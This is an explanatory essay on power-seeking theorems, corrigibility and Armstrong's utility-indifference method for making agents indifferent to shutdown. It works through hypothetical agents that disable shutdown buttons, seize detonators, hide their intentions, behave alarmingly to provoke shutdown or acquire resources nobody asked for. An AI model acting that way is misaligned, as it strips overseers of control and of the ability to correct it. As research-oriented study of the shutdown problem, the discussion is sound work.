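# Power-seeking theorems and agents that are indifferent to shutdown

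## What question is being asked, and what background does it need?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose whatever actions best achieve their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which shows that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. The theorems are usually applied to shutdown, which leaves an agent with no options, so for most goals the best plan avoids it. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began a separate line of research on designing agents that are indifferent to shutdown. Such an agent will not give up anything it values to raise or lower the probability of its own shutdown. The question is whether the theorems still predict that it will gather resources.

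Suppose a program manages a factory that makes steel brackets. It orders material, schedules the machines and can spend the firm's money. A button shuts it down, and its designers have made it indifferent to shutdown, so it would not spend a cent to prevent or cause a press of the button. The program works out that it could buy the four mills that supply its steel, and then the mills that supply everybody else. Nobody asked it to do this, and the purchases would not affect the button. Would a program that is very good at pursuing its goal buy the mills?

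### States, actions and rewards

Theorists usually study such questions in a Markov decision process (MDP), which models choice using states and actions. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the factory, it would include the steel in stock, the cash in the bank, who owns the mills, and whether the program is still running. An action is something the program can do in that state, such as placing an order. Because the world is not fully predictable, an action determines only the probability of each possible next state. For example, steel ordered today might arrive tomorrow with probability 0.9. Theorists usually model shutdown as a terminal state, which is a state that no action can leave.

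A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare policies the model needs a goal, and in an MDP the goal takes the form of a reward, a number attached to each state. It also needs a discount rate, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

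and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected total as large as possible.

The discount rate γ matters a good deal for purchases like the steel mills. Suppose the factory now earns a reward of 10 a day forever. Buying a mill ties up the firm's cash, so the reward is 0 for five days and then 20 a day forever. With γ at 0.9, carrying on as before is worth 100 and buying the mill is worth about 118. With γ at 0.8, the figures are 50 and about 33. The same program with the same goal therefore buys the mill only when γ is above about 0.87, and shutdown plays no part in the calculation.

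Another way to write down a goal is a utility function, which gives a number to each whole outcome instead of to each state along the way. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility. Suppose utility is the number of brackets made this year, in thousands. A dependable supplier guarantees 70. A cheaper one allows 100 but has a 0.2 probability of going bankrupt, in which case the factory makes nothing. The cheaper supplier's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, which is more than 70, so an expected utility maximiser chooses it.

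The two forms are closely related but not interchangeable. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out that the existing power-seeking theorems make fairly specific assumptions about goals, in particular that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time. His framework allows any utility function over final outcomes. Work on shutdown indifference also mostly uses utility functions, so applying the theorems to an indifferent agent requires some translation between the two forms.

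Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the standard argument that a capable machine would maximise expected utility, which is that other patterns of choice waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and end up no better off by their own standards. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation but is sceptical of such arguments. Everything that follows relies heavily on this assumption. Under it, saying that the program "wants" steel means only that its choices favour outcomes in which it has steel.

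### Means that many goals share

Philosophers call a goal final if it is wanted for its own sake and instrumental if it is wanted as a means to something else. The factory program's final goal is to make brackets. Getting steel is an instrumental goal, which the program would drop if it could make brackets from something cheaper. Most instrumental goals are this specific, but a few seem useful for nearly any final goal, and the debate about power-seeking starts from that observation.

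Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the first systematic case that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example was a chess-playing robot, chosen because it sounds harmless. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so Omohundro argued that it will try to stop them. He also made an argument about resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and in the version of the example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Space, time, matter and energy are similarly useful for almost any goal.

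In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, but they don't feel an urge to do it.

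Self-preservation and resource acquisition are separate entries on Bostrom's list of five, and he argues for each separately. The argument for self-preservation is that an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still there to act. Resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, materials or influence because they help with other aims. Bostrom argues that, given mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Even an agent with a tiny goal might keep acquiring resources. An agent asked for 32 paperclips could make them, then use extra resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking didn't require giving up something it valued more.

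Bostrom allowed that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get and use them, or that faces rivals of similar strength. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the part that is certain. If an agent gains new options, keeps every old one at its old value and gives up nothing in exchange, then the best result it can expect cannot get worse. Real acquisitions rarely meet these conditions. Buying a steel mill, for example, takes money and time, and other people react to it.

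An agent with several goals may not pursue something that would be useful for one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of Bostrom's thesis for this reason. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test the thesis on agents with random desires. He finds narrower tendencies, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. The thesis is therefore disputed even without considering indifference to shutdown.

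Designers presumably have one particular goal in mind, but theorists talk about "most goals" partly because designers may fail to instil the one they want. Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a system's goal from its intelligence, and a claim that covers most goals is one of the few predictions we can make.

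### The shutdown problem

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the survival half of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The arithmetic is the same as for the unreliable supplier. Suppose the factory program will make 100 thousand brackets this year if it keeps running and none if someone presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.2. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 80. If disabling the button takes effort that would otherwise have made 5 thousand brackets, disabling it has an expected utility of 95. The program disables the button because that has the higher expected utility, which requires no fear of death or grudge against its owners.

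Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made this into a design problem. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its developers, which includes accepting shutdown. The researchers asked for a utility function that would lead an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, but give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. An agent that found shutdown too attractive might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button. The agent should also build successors or helpers only if they obey shutdown commands. In everything else, it should pursue its normal goal.

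Soares and colleagues thought the obvious fix, a penalty for tampering with the shutdown button, was a poor one. The agent would still gain from staying on, so it would have reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It would be better to build an agent that never has the incentive. Armstrong's method tries to do this by adjusting the agent's utility so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button.

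Later writers have trimmed the list. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown from his own version, since he does not assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Every version requires competence, because a program that left its button alone but made no brackets would be safe but useless. A program competent at making brackets, however, will notice that it could acquire more resources, for example by buying steel mills.

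### Two hunches about the steel mills

Many people's first reaction is that indifference to shutdown removes the whole worry about power-seeking. On this view, the case for power-seeking was always about survival, and resources mattered as a means to it. Parts of the literature do read like that. In their closing discussion, Turner and colleagues argue from their results that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them. They only conjecture about resources, "extrapolating" from those results to expect that agents with a discount rate near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad calls them "somewhat terse" here and notes that they offer no extended argument for the step.

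Bostrom's examples lend the hunch some further support, because several of the uses he finds for surplus matter are defensive, such as backup systems and perimeter defences. An agent with no interest in staying switched on loses much of its reason to defend a perimeter. Writers also commonly treat survival and resources as two forms of one thing. Tarsney counts both as power, because a dead agent has no power to pursue its goals, and Conitzer describes power-seeking as a generalisation of self-preservation. If survival is the core case, one might expect an agent that is indifferent to shutdown not to seek other forms of power either.

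The contrary hunch is that indifference to shutdown changes how the factory program treats its button but not how much it wants steel. The chess robot wants money for tutors because tutors improve its chess, and that reason doesn't depend on an off switch. Omohundro's argument about resources holds without his claims about self-protection, as does Bostrom's remark that more computing power would let an agent run faster. In every future in which nobody presses the button, the factory program has brackets to make, and cheap steel helps it make them.

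Conitzer considers a more extreme case, an AI whose main goal is to get itself shut down. He warns that it might still gather power for as long as it could not reach the off switch, possibly in order to reach it. This AI seeks shutdown rather than being indifferent to it, so the example does not settle what the factory program would do. But it does show that an agent can have a motive to gather resources without wanting to survive for its own sake.

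Both hunches are about what the arguments for power-seeking depend on. This is easier to check for the theorems than for the informal arguments, where people can keep trading examples. A proof has stated assumptions, so anyone can see whether an agent's aversion to shutdown is among them.

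## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about options and resources?

Most power-seeking theorems rest on a counting argument. If one choice leaves more futures open than another, more goals have their best future among those it leaves open, so the best plan for most goals starts with that choice. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which the agent decides both which options to keep and whether to shut down. The example shows which parts of the argument need the shutdown state.

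### Two rooms and a shutdown state

From its starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't undo any of these actions. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and beyond it a top state and a bottom state. In the right room, the agent can stay at the top or the bottom forever or move between them. The left room is the same except that an agent at the top has to move to the bottom at the next step. Shutdown is a terminal state. Counting the starting point, there are eight states.

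Turner and colleagues compare options before choosing a goal by describing each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. A visit at step t counts as γᵗ. An agent that has shut down has only one visit distribution, with 1/(1 − γ) for the shutdown state and 0 for every other state. An agent at the bottom of the left room has two, because it can stay or alternate. An agent at the bottom of the right room has three, because it can also move to the top and stay there. A policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each entry times that state's reward.

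Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and their measure of it, POWER, is an average over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent gets starting from state s, and E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

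Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets one such number forever, so its POWER is 1/2. At the bottom of the right room, the agent can pick the better of two states and stay there. The larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. At the bottom of the left room, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is lower than in the right room because the agent can be in the top state only every other step, even when that state is the better one.

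These values match intuition, but they depend on the choice of distribution. If we knew that the agent's goal rewarded only shutdown, the same formula would give the shutdown state the highest POWER.

### Counting the versions of a goal

Turner and colleagues compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself to avoid relying on one distribution. A goal's orbit is the set of all versions made by swapping which states get which rewards. A goal with eight different rewards for the eight states has 8! = 40,320 versions. Going right beats going left "for most goals" if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour right as strictly favour left. The definition extends to probability distributions over goals, whose orbits come from the same swaps.

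The definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tie satisfies it. For example, a goal that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has eight versions, of which three favour the left room and three favour the right. A goal that gives a reward of 1 in two states has 28 versions. With γ at 0.9, going right is best in ten of them, going left in eight and shutdown in seven, while left and right are equally good in the other three. The count also gives every version equal weight, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it, which limits what we can predict from it about any single agent.

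### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9, the general result about options, compares two actions. It requires the futures available after the first action to contain a copy of those available after the second, meaning that some set of pairwise swaps between states turns every visit distribution available after the second action into one available after the first. In the example, the swaps exchange the two entrances, the two top states and the two bottom states. Every plan for the left room then becomes a plan for the right room, where the agent can also stay at the top.

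The proposition has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- For most goals, the action with more options leads to at least as much POWER, provided that the other action never leads back to the starting state.
- For most goals, the action with more options is optimal at least as often, provided that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking one of these two actions now.

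Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If the larger side also offers a future that has no match on the smaller side and is the single best future for some goal, the comparison can't hold in reverse at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof pairs each goal that makes left strictly better than right with the goal produced by swapping the rewards between the rooms. After the swap, the right room offers everything that made the left room attractive, and the left room offers no more than the right room did before, so the new goal makes right strictly better. Different goals have different partners, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left. In the orbit of 28, the eight versions that favour left pair off with eight of the ten that favour right. Each of the remaining two has one reward at the top of the left room, where the agent can't stay, and the other at the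 top or bottom of the right room, where it can.

Thorstad, who presents this example, reads the result as also showing that most goals favour either room over shutdown at any discount rate. But the required copy doesn't exist for that comparison, because an agent that shuts down spends every later step in one state, while an agent that enters a room first spends a step in the entrance. More versions of a goal can then favour shutdown than favour a room. For example, a goal might give −1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Shutting down avoids the penalty unless it falls on the shutdown state, while going left incurs it if it falls on the entrance or the bottom state. Two versions of this goal therefore favour shutdown over the left room, and only one favours the left room.

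### Larger sets of end states

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a different theorem, which applies to agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. They treat this as the case where γ equals 1. Only the pattern the agent eventually settles into affects this average. From the starting point, the agent can reach six such patterns: staying shut down, staying at the bottom of the left room, alternating in the left room, staying at the top of the right room, staying at the bottom of the right room, and alternating in the right room. The last is never strictly best, because staying in the better of the right room's two states is at least as good.

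Theorem 6.13 compares a larger and a smaller set of these patterns. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, and that the states in the two sets not appear in any pattern outside them that could be strictly best for some goal. Then for most goals, the best long-run average lies in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller. The proof again swaps rewards between matching states. This theorem is easier to apply than Proposition 6.9 because the paths that lead to the patterns don't have to match.

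Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, then for most goals the agent does at least as well by settling into some pattern other than staying in the chosen state. If there are at least two others, it is false that for most goals the agent does at least as well by staying in the chosen state. Whenever staying in the chosen state is best, swapping its reward with that of another such state makes staying in the other state best.

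The corollary is about where agents end up, so an agent may still pass through a state without staying there. In Turner and colleagues' illustration, a robot that could idle in the centre of a room will usually not settle on that exact spot, but it may well cross it. But an agent can't pass through a terminal state such as shutdown, so avoiding it as a final state means never entering it. From this, they conclude that average-reward agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while other moves leave thousands of long-run patterns available.

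The argument doesn't depend on shutdown's resemblance to death. By the same corollary, most goals in the two-room example also lead the agent to avoid ending up at the top of the right room. Thorstad's Dreamland Problem replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals lead the agent to enter it. Thorstad takes this as an objection, since either the danger has an easy fix or the counting argument is a poor guide to behaviour. The example also shows that the proofs depend on how many end states a choice leaves open, whether or not the agent stays active in any useful sense.

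The restriction to average reward also matters, because Turner and colleagues leave for future work the link between what is optimal for average reward and what is optimal at a discount rate slightly below 1. They do prove that POWER changes continuously as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to 1.

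### Agents that do not find the best policy

Real systems rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a broader property, retargetability. A procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and produces a choice is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swapping values in the parameter can move its choice from the first set to the second.

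The main illustration is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes. The player can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either an apple or a cherry. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, each giving a different version of the utility function.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
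| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Swapping the values of ghost and apple turns each of the two versions that favour the ghost into one that favours the apple, and swapping ghost and cherry turns each into one that favours the cherry. The four resulting versions are all different, so twice as many versions favour survival as favour death.

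Definition 3.5 generalises this to n partners. A procedure is retargetable in this stronger sense from a set A to a set B if, for every orbit, there are n rearrangements of the parameter that meet three conditions:

1. Each rearrangement turns any version that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new version is still among the parameters that the analysis allows.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same version, even if they start from different ones.

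Theorem 3.6 then guarantees that in every orbit, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. The proof counts the partners of the versions that favour A. These partners form n groups, each as large as the original set, and no two groups overlap. Turner and colleagues had asked whether having many such rearrangements would guarantee a stronger tendency, and the theorem shows that it does. The second condition can fail if designers allow only certain goals, such as goals built to make an agent indifferent to shutdown, because a swap may produce a goal outside the permitted set, and that partner doesn't count.

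Turner and Tadepalli prove that, when B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged, the tendency holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. This includes an agent that minimises utility and a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. With a threshold of 3 in the Pac-Man example, a satisficer is certain to choose fruit in two of the six versions and equally likely to choose fruit or the ghost in the other four. Even a procedure that ignores its goal and picks at random qualifies, since two of the three outcomes are fruit, but one that always chooses the ghost does not. The theorem therefore covers far more than skilled planners, which also means that a tendency of this kind can arise without any planning.

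Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts in one room of a temple and collects treasure from others. They first suppose that the goal gives a value to the screen at step 1,000, and that any screen can have any value. Far more screens can be reached only by leaving the first room than can be reached by staying, because leaving gives the player access to other rooms, scores and collections of items. If there are n times as many, then in every orbit at least n times as many versions of the goal lead a reward-maximising player to leave as to stay.

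The ratio shrinks for goals closer to those a designer might write. Turner and Tadepalli also consider goals that value only the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. For these goals the guaranteed ratio is three to one.

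Their argument about trained agents is less formal. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the items' values could not have redirected it to another room. They expect a better explorer such as Go-Explore to be much easier to redirect, and speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. Their claim that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world depends on both the theorem and this speculation.

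### What follows about resources

None of these theorems includes a quantity for money, steel or computing power. In the Montezuma's Revenge analysis, a sword counts because the goal gives it a value, and the player doesn't need it for anything else. The theorems apply to a resource such as money only if having more of it gives the agent more options, in the sense of more reachable futures, and anyone who applies the theorems has to show that it does.

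Suppose the factory program can buy the steel mills only today, and its decision is final. If buying them leaves open a match for every long-run arrangement that refusing would, plus some others, then Theorem 6.13 implies that most goals favour buying, at least for average reward. Turner and colleagues call this a "fork in the road" and think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

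The match requirement is hard to meet, though. Buying the mills might use up cash that could have built a second factory. Some arrangements would then disappear, and they may have no counterpart among the new ones. If the mills will still be for sale next week, the program can refuse today and keep the arrangements with the mills available too. It then no longer faces two separate sets of futures, and the argument gives it no reason to buy now.

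Even when a state clearly has more POWER, going there may not be optimal for most goals. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example with two possible moves. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the same three. With random rewards, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3. In two cases out of three, the agent can reach the best end state by either route, and going north is a detour. POWER averages how well the agent can do, so a large benefit for a few goals can raise it without changing the best route for the rest. For example, a steel mill could be very valuable for a few goals and a waste of time for most.

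Turner and colleagues' claim that agents will accumulate resources at other people's expense remains a conjecture, because the MDPs in their theorems contain only one agent. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### The premise-shifting objection

Thorstad argues that the problem is more than a missing proof. The argument he examines, that AI systems will disempower humanity, needs the premise that many agents are likely to pursue some goals so far that success would disempower humanity permanently. In his view, Turner and colleagues instead support the premise that an agent already pursuing such goals would resist being shut down. That premise explains why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous agent, but not why the agent would be dangerous to begin with. He calls this substitution premise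 shifting.

He considers two arguments that the theorems imply agents will seek resources. The first is that agents preserve their options, and preserving options requires taking as many resources as possible. He replies, drawing on Gallow's work, that disempowering people might remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Even an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

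Another claim is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. Thorstad answers that POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the resource conjecture, but a less convincing account of everything Turner and colleagues prove. Proposition 6.9 compares the left room with the right room, and shutdown is on neither side of the comparison. Thorstad also wants support for a claim about catastrophe, which is much stronger than the claim that the factory program would buy some mills. An agent could acquire resources that nobody wanted it to have without coming close to disempowering humanity.

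### A model of resources without shutdown

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. More resources allow more actions, and actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the best plan available. The model has no shutdown state and no discounting.

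Their main results concern a region to which the agent is "indifferent", meaning that the region's final state makes no difference to its utility. This is unrelated to indifference to shutdown. Whether the agent leaves such a region alone depends on whether the region offers what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields new resources and returns any that were borrowed.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This means only that taking them doesn't harm the agent's goal. Theorem 2 gives a stronger result for cases where the extracted resources make possible a plan for the other regions that beats every plan without them. In those cases, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as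 long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four cells, and the agent cares only about the number of 1s in the first, where every cell starts at 0. If it used only the first region, it would have to burn two cells to get the energy to change the other two, and would finish with two 1s. By burning all four cells in the second region, it can finish with four, so every optimal plan destroys the second region completely. The agent does this even though nothing in this world can shut it down.

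The theorems are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find the informal argument obvious will think them trivial. The conclusions depend mostly on the conditions, one of which is stricter than its informal description suggests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "cheap lunch" as something that eventually returns the resources it uses, such as solar panels that take energy at first and repay it later. Their formal definition, however, requires every step to return all the resources it used. A mill that ties up the factory's cash for five days doesn't meet this definition, even if buying it would be the best plan. The model also leaves out uncertainty, and it shows what any one goal implies when the conditions hold, but not how many goals meet them.

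In the theorems, other people matter only through their effect on what the agent's actions use up and what they achieve. An owner who resists makes resources harder to take, and an owner willing to sell may make trade the easiest way to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade and cooperate as long as this gains it more than force would. They doubt that a very powerful agent would leave inhabited regions untouched, since an average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Whether the agent would gain more than it used up by taking that energy is an empirical question that the theorems can't answer. But they do include a proof that leads from the usefulness of resources to the agent taking them, which Turner and colleagues' results lack.

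### Resources as protection and resources as options

An agent might therefore acquire resources to protect itself against shutdown, or because they make more or better futures available. The factory program could buy the local power company so that nobody could cut off its electricity. The steel mills serve the second purpose by providing cheap steel. Thorstad does not separate the two reasons when he suggests that an agent might take resources both to widen its own options and to stop people from using those resources to take its options away.

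The argument that agents would seek resources to protect themselves from shutdown starts from Corollary 6.14, which implies that most average-reward agents have a reason to avoid shutdown. The argument also requires that resources make shutdown less likely and that this reduction be worth what the agent gives up to get them, but the corollary establishes neither. An agent with only this motive would have no reason to keep acquiring resources once more of them stopped making shutdown less likely.

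The argument that resources are valuable as options depends on either the matching conditions in Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 or a "cheap lunch" in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. It doesn't require the agent to prefer avoiding shutdown. How far an agent would go to get more resources depends on how useful they would be to its goal.

If the shutdown state is removed from the two-room example, the agent has nothing to protect itself against, but it still has to choose between left and right. The proof of Proposition 6.9 is unchanged because its swaps never involved the shutdown state. A goal that rewards two of the seven remaining states has 21 versions, and they divide as before, with ten favoring right, eight favoring left and three tied. Making an agent indifferent to shutdown is a different kind of change, because the designers alter the goal and leave the shutdown state in place.

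## How is an agent made indifferent to shutdown?

A simple factory program can be made to stop on command with code that halts it when someone presses the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference page, explains that a program that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove that code, because halting means making fewer brackets. The designers therefore have to change the program's goal as well, which Armstrong's method, known as utility indifference, is meant to do.

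### Armstrong's construction

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with the example of an AI wired to explosives. Someone holds the detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns on humanity. A capable AI that meant to do so would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The person could then still destroy it.

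To set the two utilities equal by hand, the designers would need to know how much the AI valued a successful rebellion. If they knew that, they could make rebellion worthless to it. Armstrong wanted a method that would work even if the utility function was too complicated for people to understand. His adjustment depends on one event, X, with two outcomes. In the factory example, the program shuts down if the outcome is 1 and carries on if it is 0.

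The method sorts possible worlds into groups according to their history up to X. Two worlds belong to the same group, E, if they are identical until X happens. Each group has a part E₁, where the outcome is 1, and a part E₀, where it is 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the agent's expected utilities in the two parts. The new utility function, v, is the same as the old one, u, in E₀ and in any world where X never happens. In E₁ it is

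v(world) = u(world) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose that in one history the factory has had a good year, and the agent expects a utility of 100 if it carries on and 20 if it shuts down. The method adds 80 to the utility of every shutdown world with that history. In another history, a fire has destroyed half the machines and the expected utilities are 50 and 10, so the method adds 40. Shutdown worlds with the same history get the same addition, so the agent's preferences among them don't change. If an orderly shutdown after the good year was worth 25 and a messy one 15, they are now worth 105 and 95.

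In every group, the two parts now have equal expected utility, so changing the probability of shutdown does not change the value of any plan. The agent's decisions before X happens therefore do not depend on that probability (Armstrong's Theorem 2.3).

The comments under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's online post about the idea, include an example of why each history needs its own shift. An AI values survival at 2, shutdown with a backup copy at 2, and shutdown without one at 0. If there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, shutdown is worth 1 on average, and adding 1 to every shutdown world makes the AI indifferent. But if it then discovers that there is no backup, shutdown is worth only 1, so the AI prefers to survive. Grouping worlds by history avoids this by adding 2 to shutdown worlds without a backup and nothing to those with one.

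The adjustment makes the agent indifferent only to the chosen event. A commenter on the same post argued that the AI in the explosives example would still hide its intentions, since the person might have other ways to stop it, such as phoning the power plant. Armstrong accepted that ignoring the explosives might make little difference in that case, but thought it could still help, for example by giving people time while the AI dealt with other safeguards first.

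### A random event outside the agent's control

Armstrong recommended that X be something like a quantum measurement, because the probability of each outcome then stays constant whatever the agent learns or does, and both outcomes remain possible. If the agent worked out that outcome 0 could not happen, U(E₀) would be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

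*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers have to define only this event for the agent, which is easier than defining what counts as pressing the button. They can make blocking extremely rare, so that shutdown almost always works. The agent values the signal passing and being blocked equally, so it has no reason to protect itself from this kind of shutdown.

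The agent then behaves as if the event will always block the signal. Designers could get similar behaviour by making the AI believe this, but Armstrong thought that giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous results. For example, the AI might later see something happen that it had believed impossible. His method changes only what the agent values, so its beliefs can remain accurate. If designers changed the value of carrying on to match the value of shutdown, rather than the reverse, the agent would behave as if the signal always got through.

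Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define precisely the requirement that the agent can't influence the event. They call an event "unriggable" if its probability, at every point in the agent's history, is the same for every policy the agent could follow. They compare two agents betting on a coin toss. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other has accurate beliefs but gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of its bet. Both will accept a bet on tails at any odds, because the first is certain it will win and the second gets the same reward on heads whether or not it bets.

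This equivalence provably holds for any unriggable event. The second agent can't change how often it gets the fixed reward, so only the other outcome affects its choices. If it could influence the coin, it would have a reason to make heads more likely when the fixed reward was high and less likely when it was low. Most agents capable enough to cause concern could influence whether someone presses a shutdown button, so a fixed reward for shutdown would give them the same kind of reason to cause or prevent it.

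### Why a fixed payoff fails

Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, studied this problem in a model with three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, a₂.

The agent knows how likely a press is after each first action. The programmers have two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt to describe what they want, which may contain mistakes. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. In the model, the programmers have already written U_S, although Soares and colleagues think this would be hard in practice. For example, an agent running a building site might endanger people if it stopped all its heavy machinery at once.

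The task is to combine the agent's normal goal, U_N, with U_S into one function, U, that meets the five requirements for the shutdown problem. The simplest attempt uses U_N if no one presses the button and U_S if someone does. U_S gives a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down and a lower one for anything else. Any such c will make the agent shut down once someone has pressed the button, but the size of c also affects what the agent does beforehand.

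Suppose again that the factory program will make 100 thousand brackets if it keeps running, that the probability of a press is 0.2, and that disabling the button would reduce its output by 5 thousand brackets. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2c, or 80 + 0.2c. If it disables the button, its utility is 95, so it will disable the button if c is below 75. Theorem 1 generalises this to any case where the agent can give up some normal utility to make a press less likely. The agent will do so if c is low enough.

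A high payoff gives the program the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. Suppose it could raise the probability of a press to 0.6 by behaving alarmingly, again giving up 5 thousand brackets. Its expected utility would be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6c, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is above 105. By Theorem 2, there is always such an upper threshold when the agent can give up some utility to make a press more likely.

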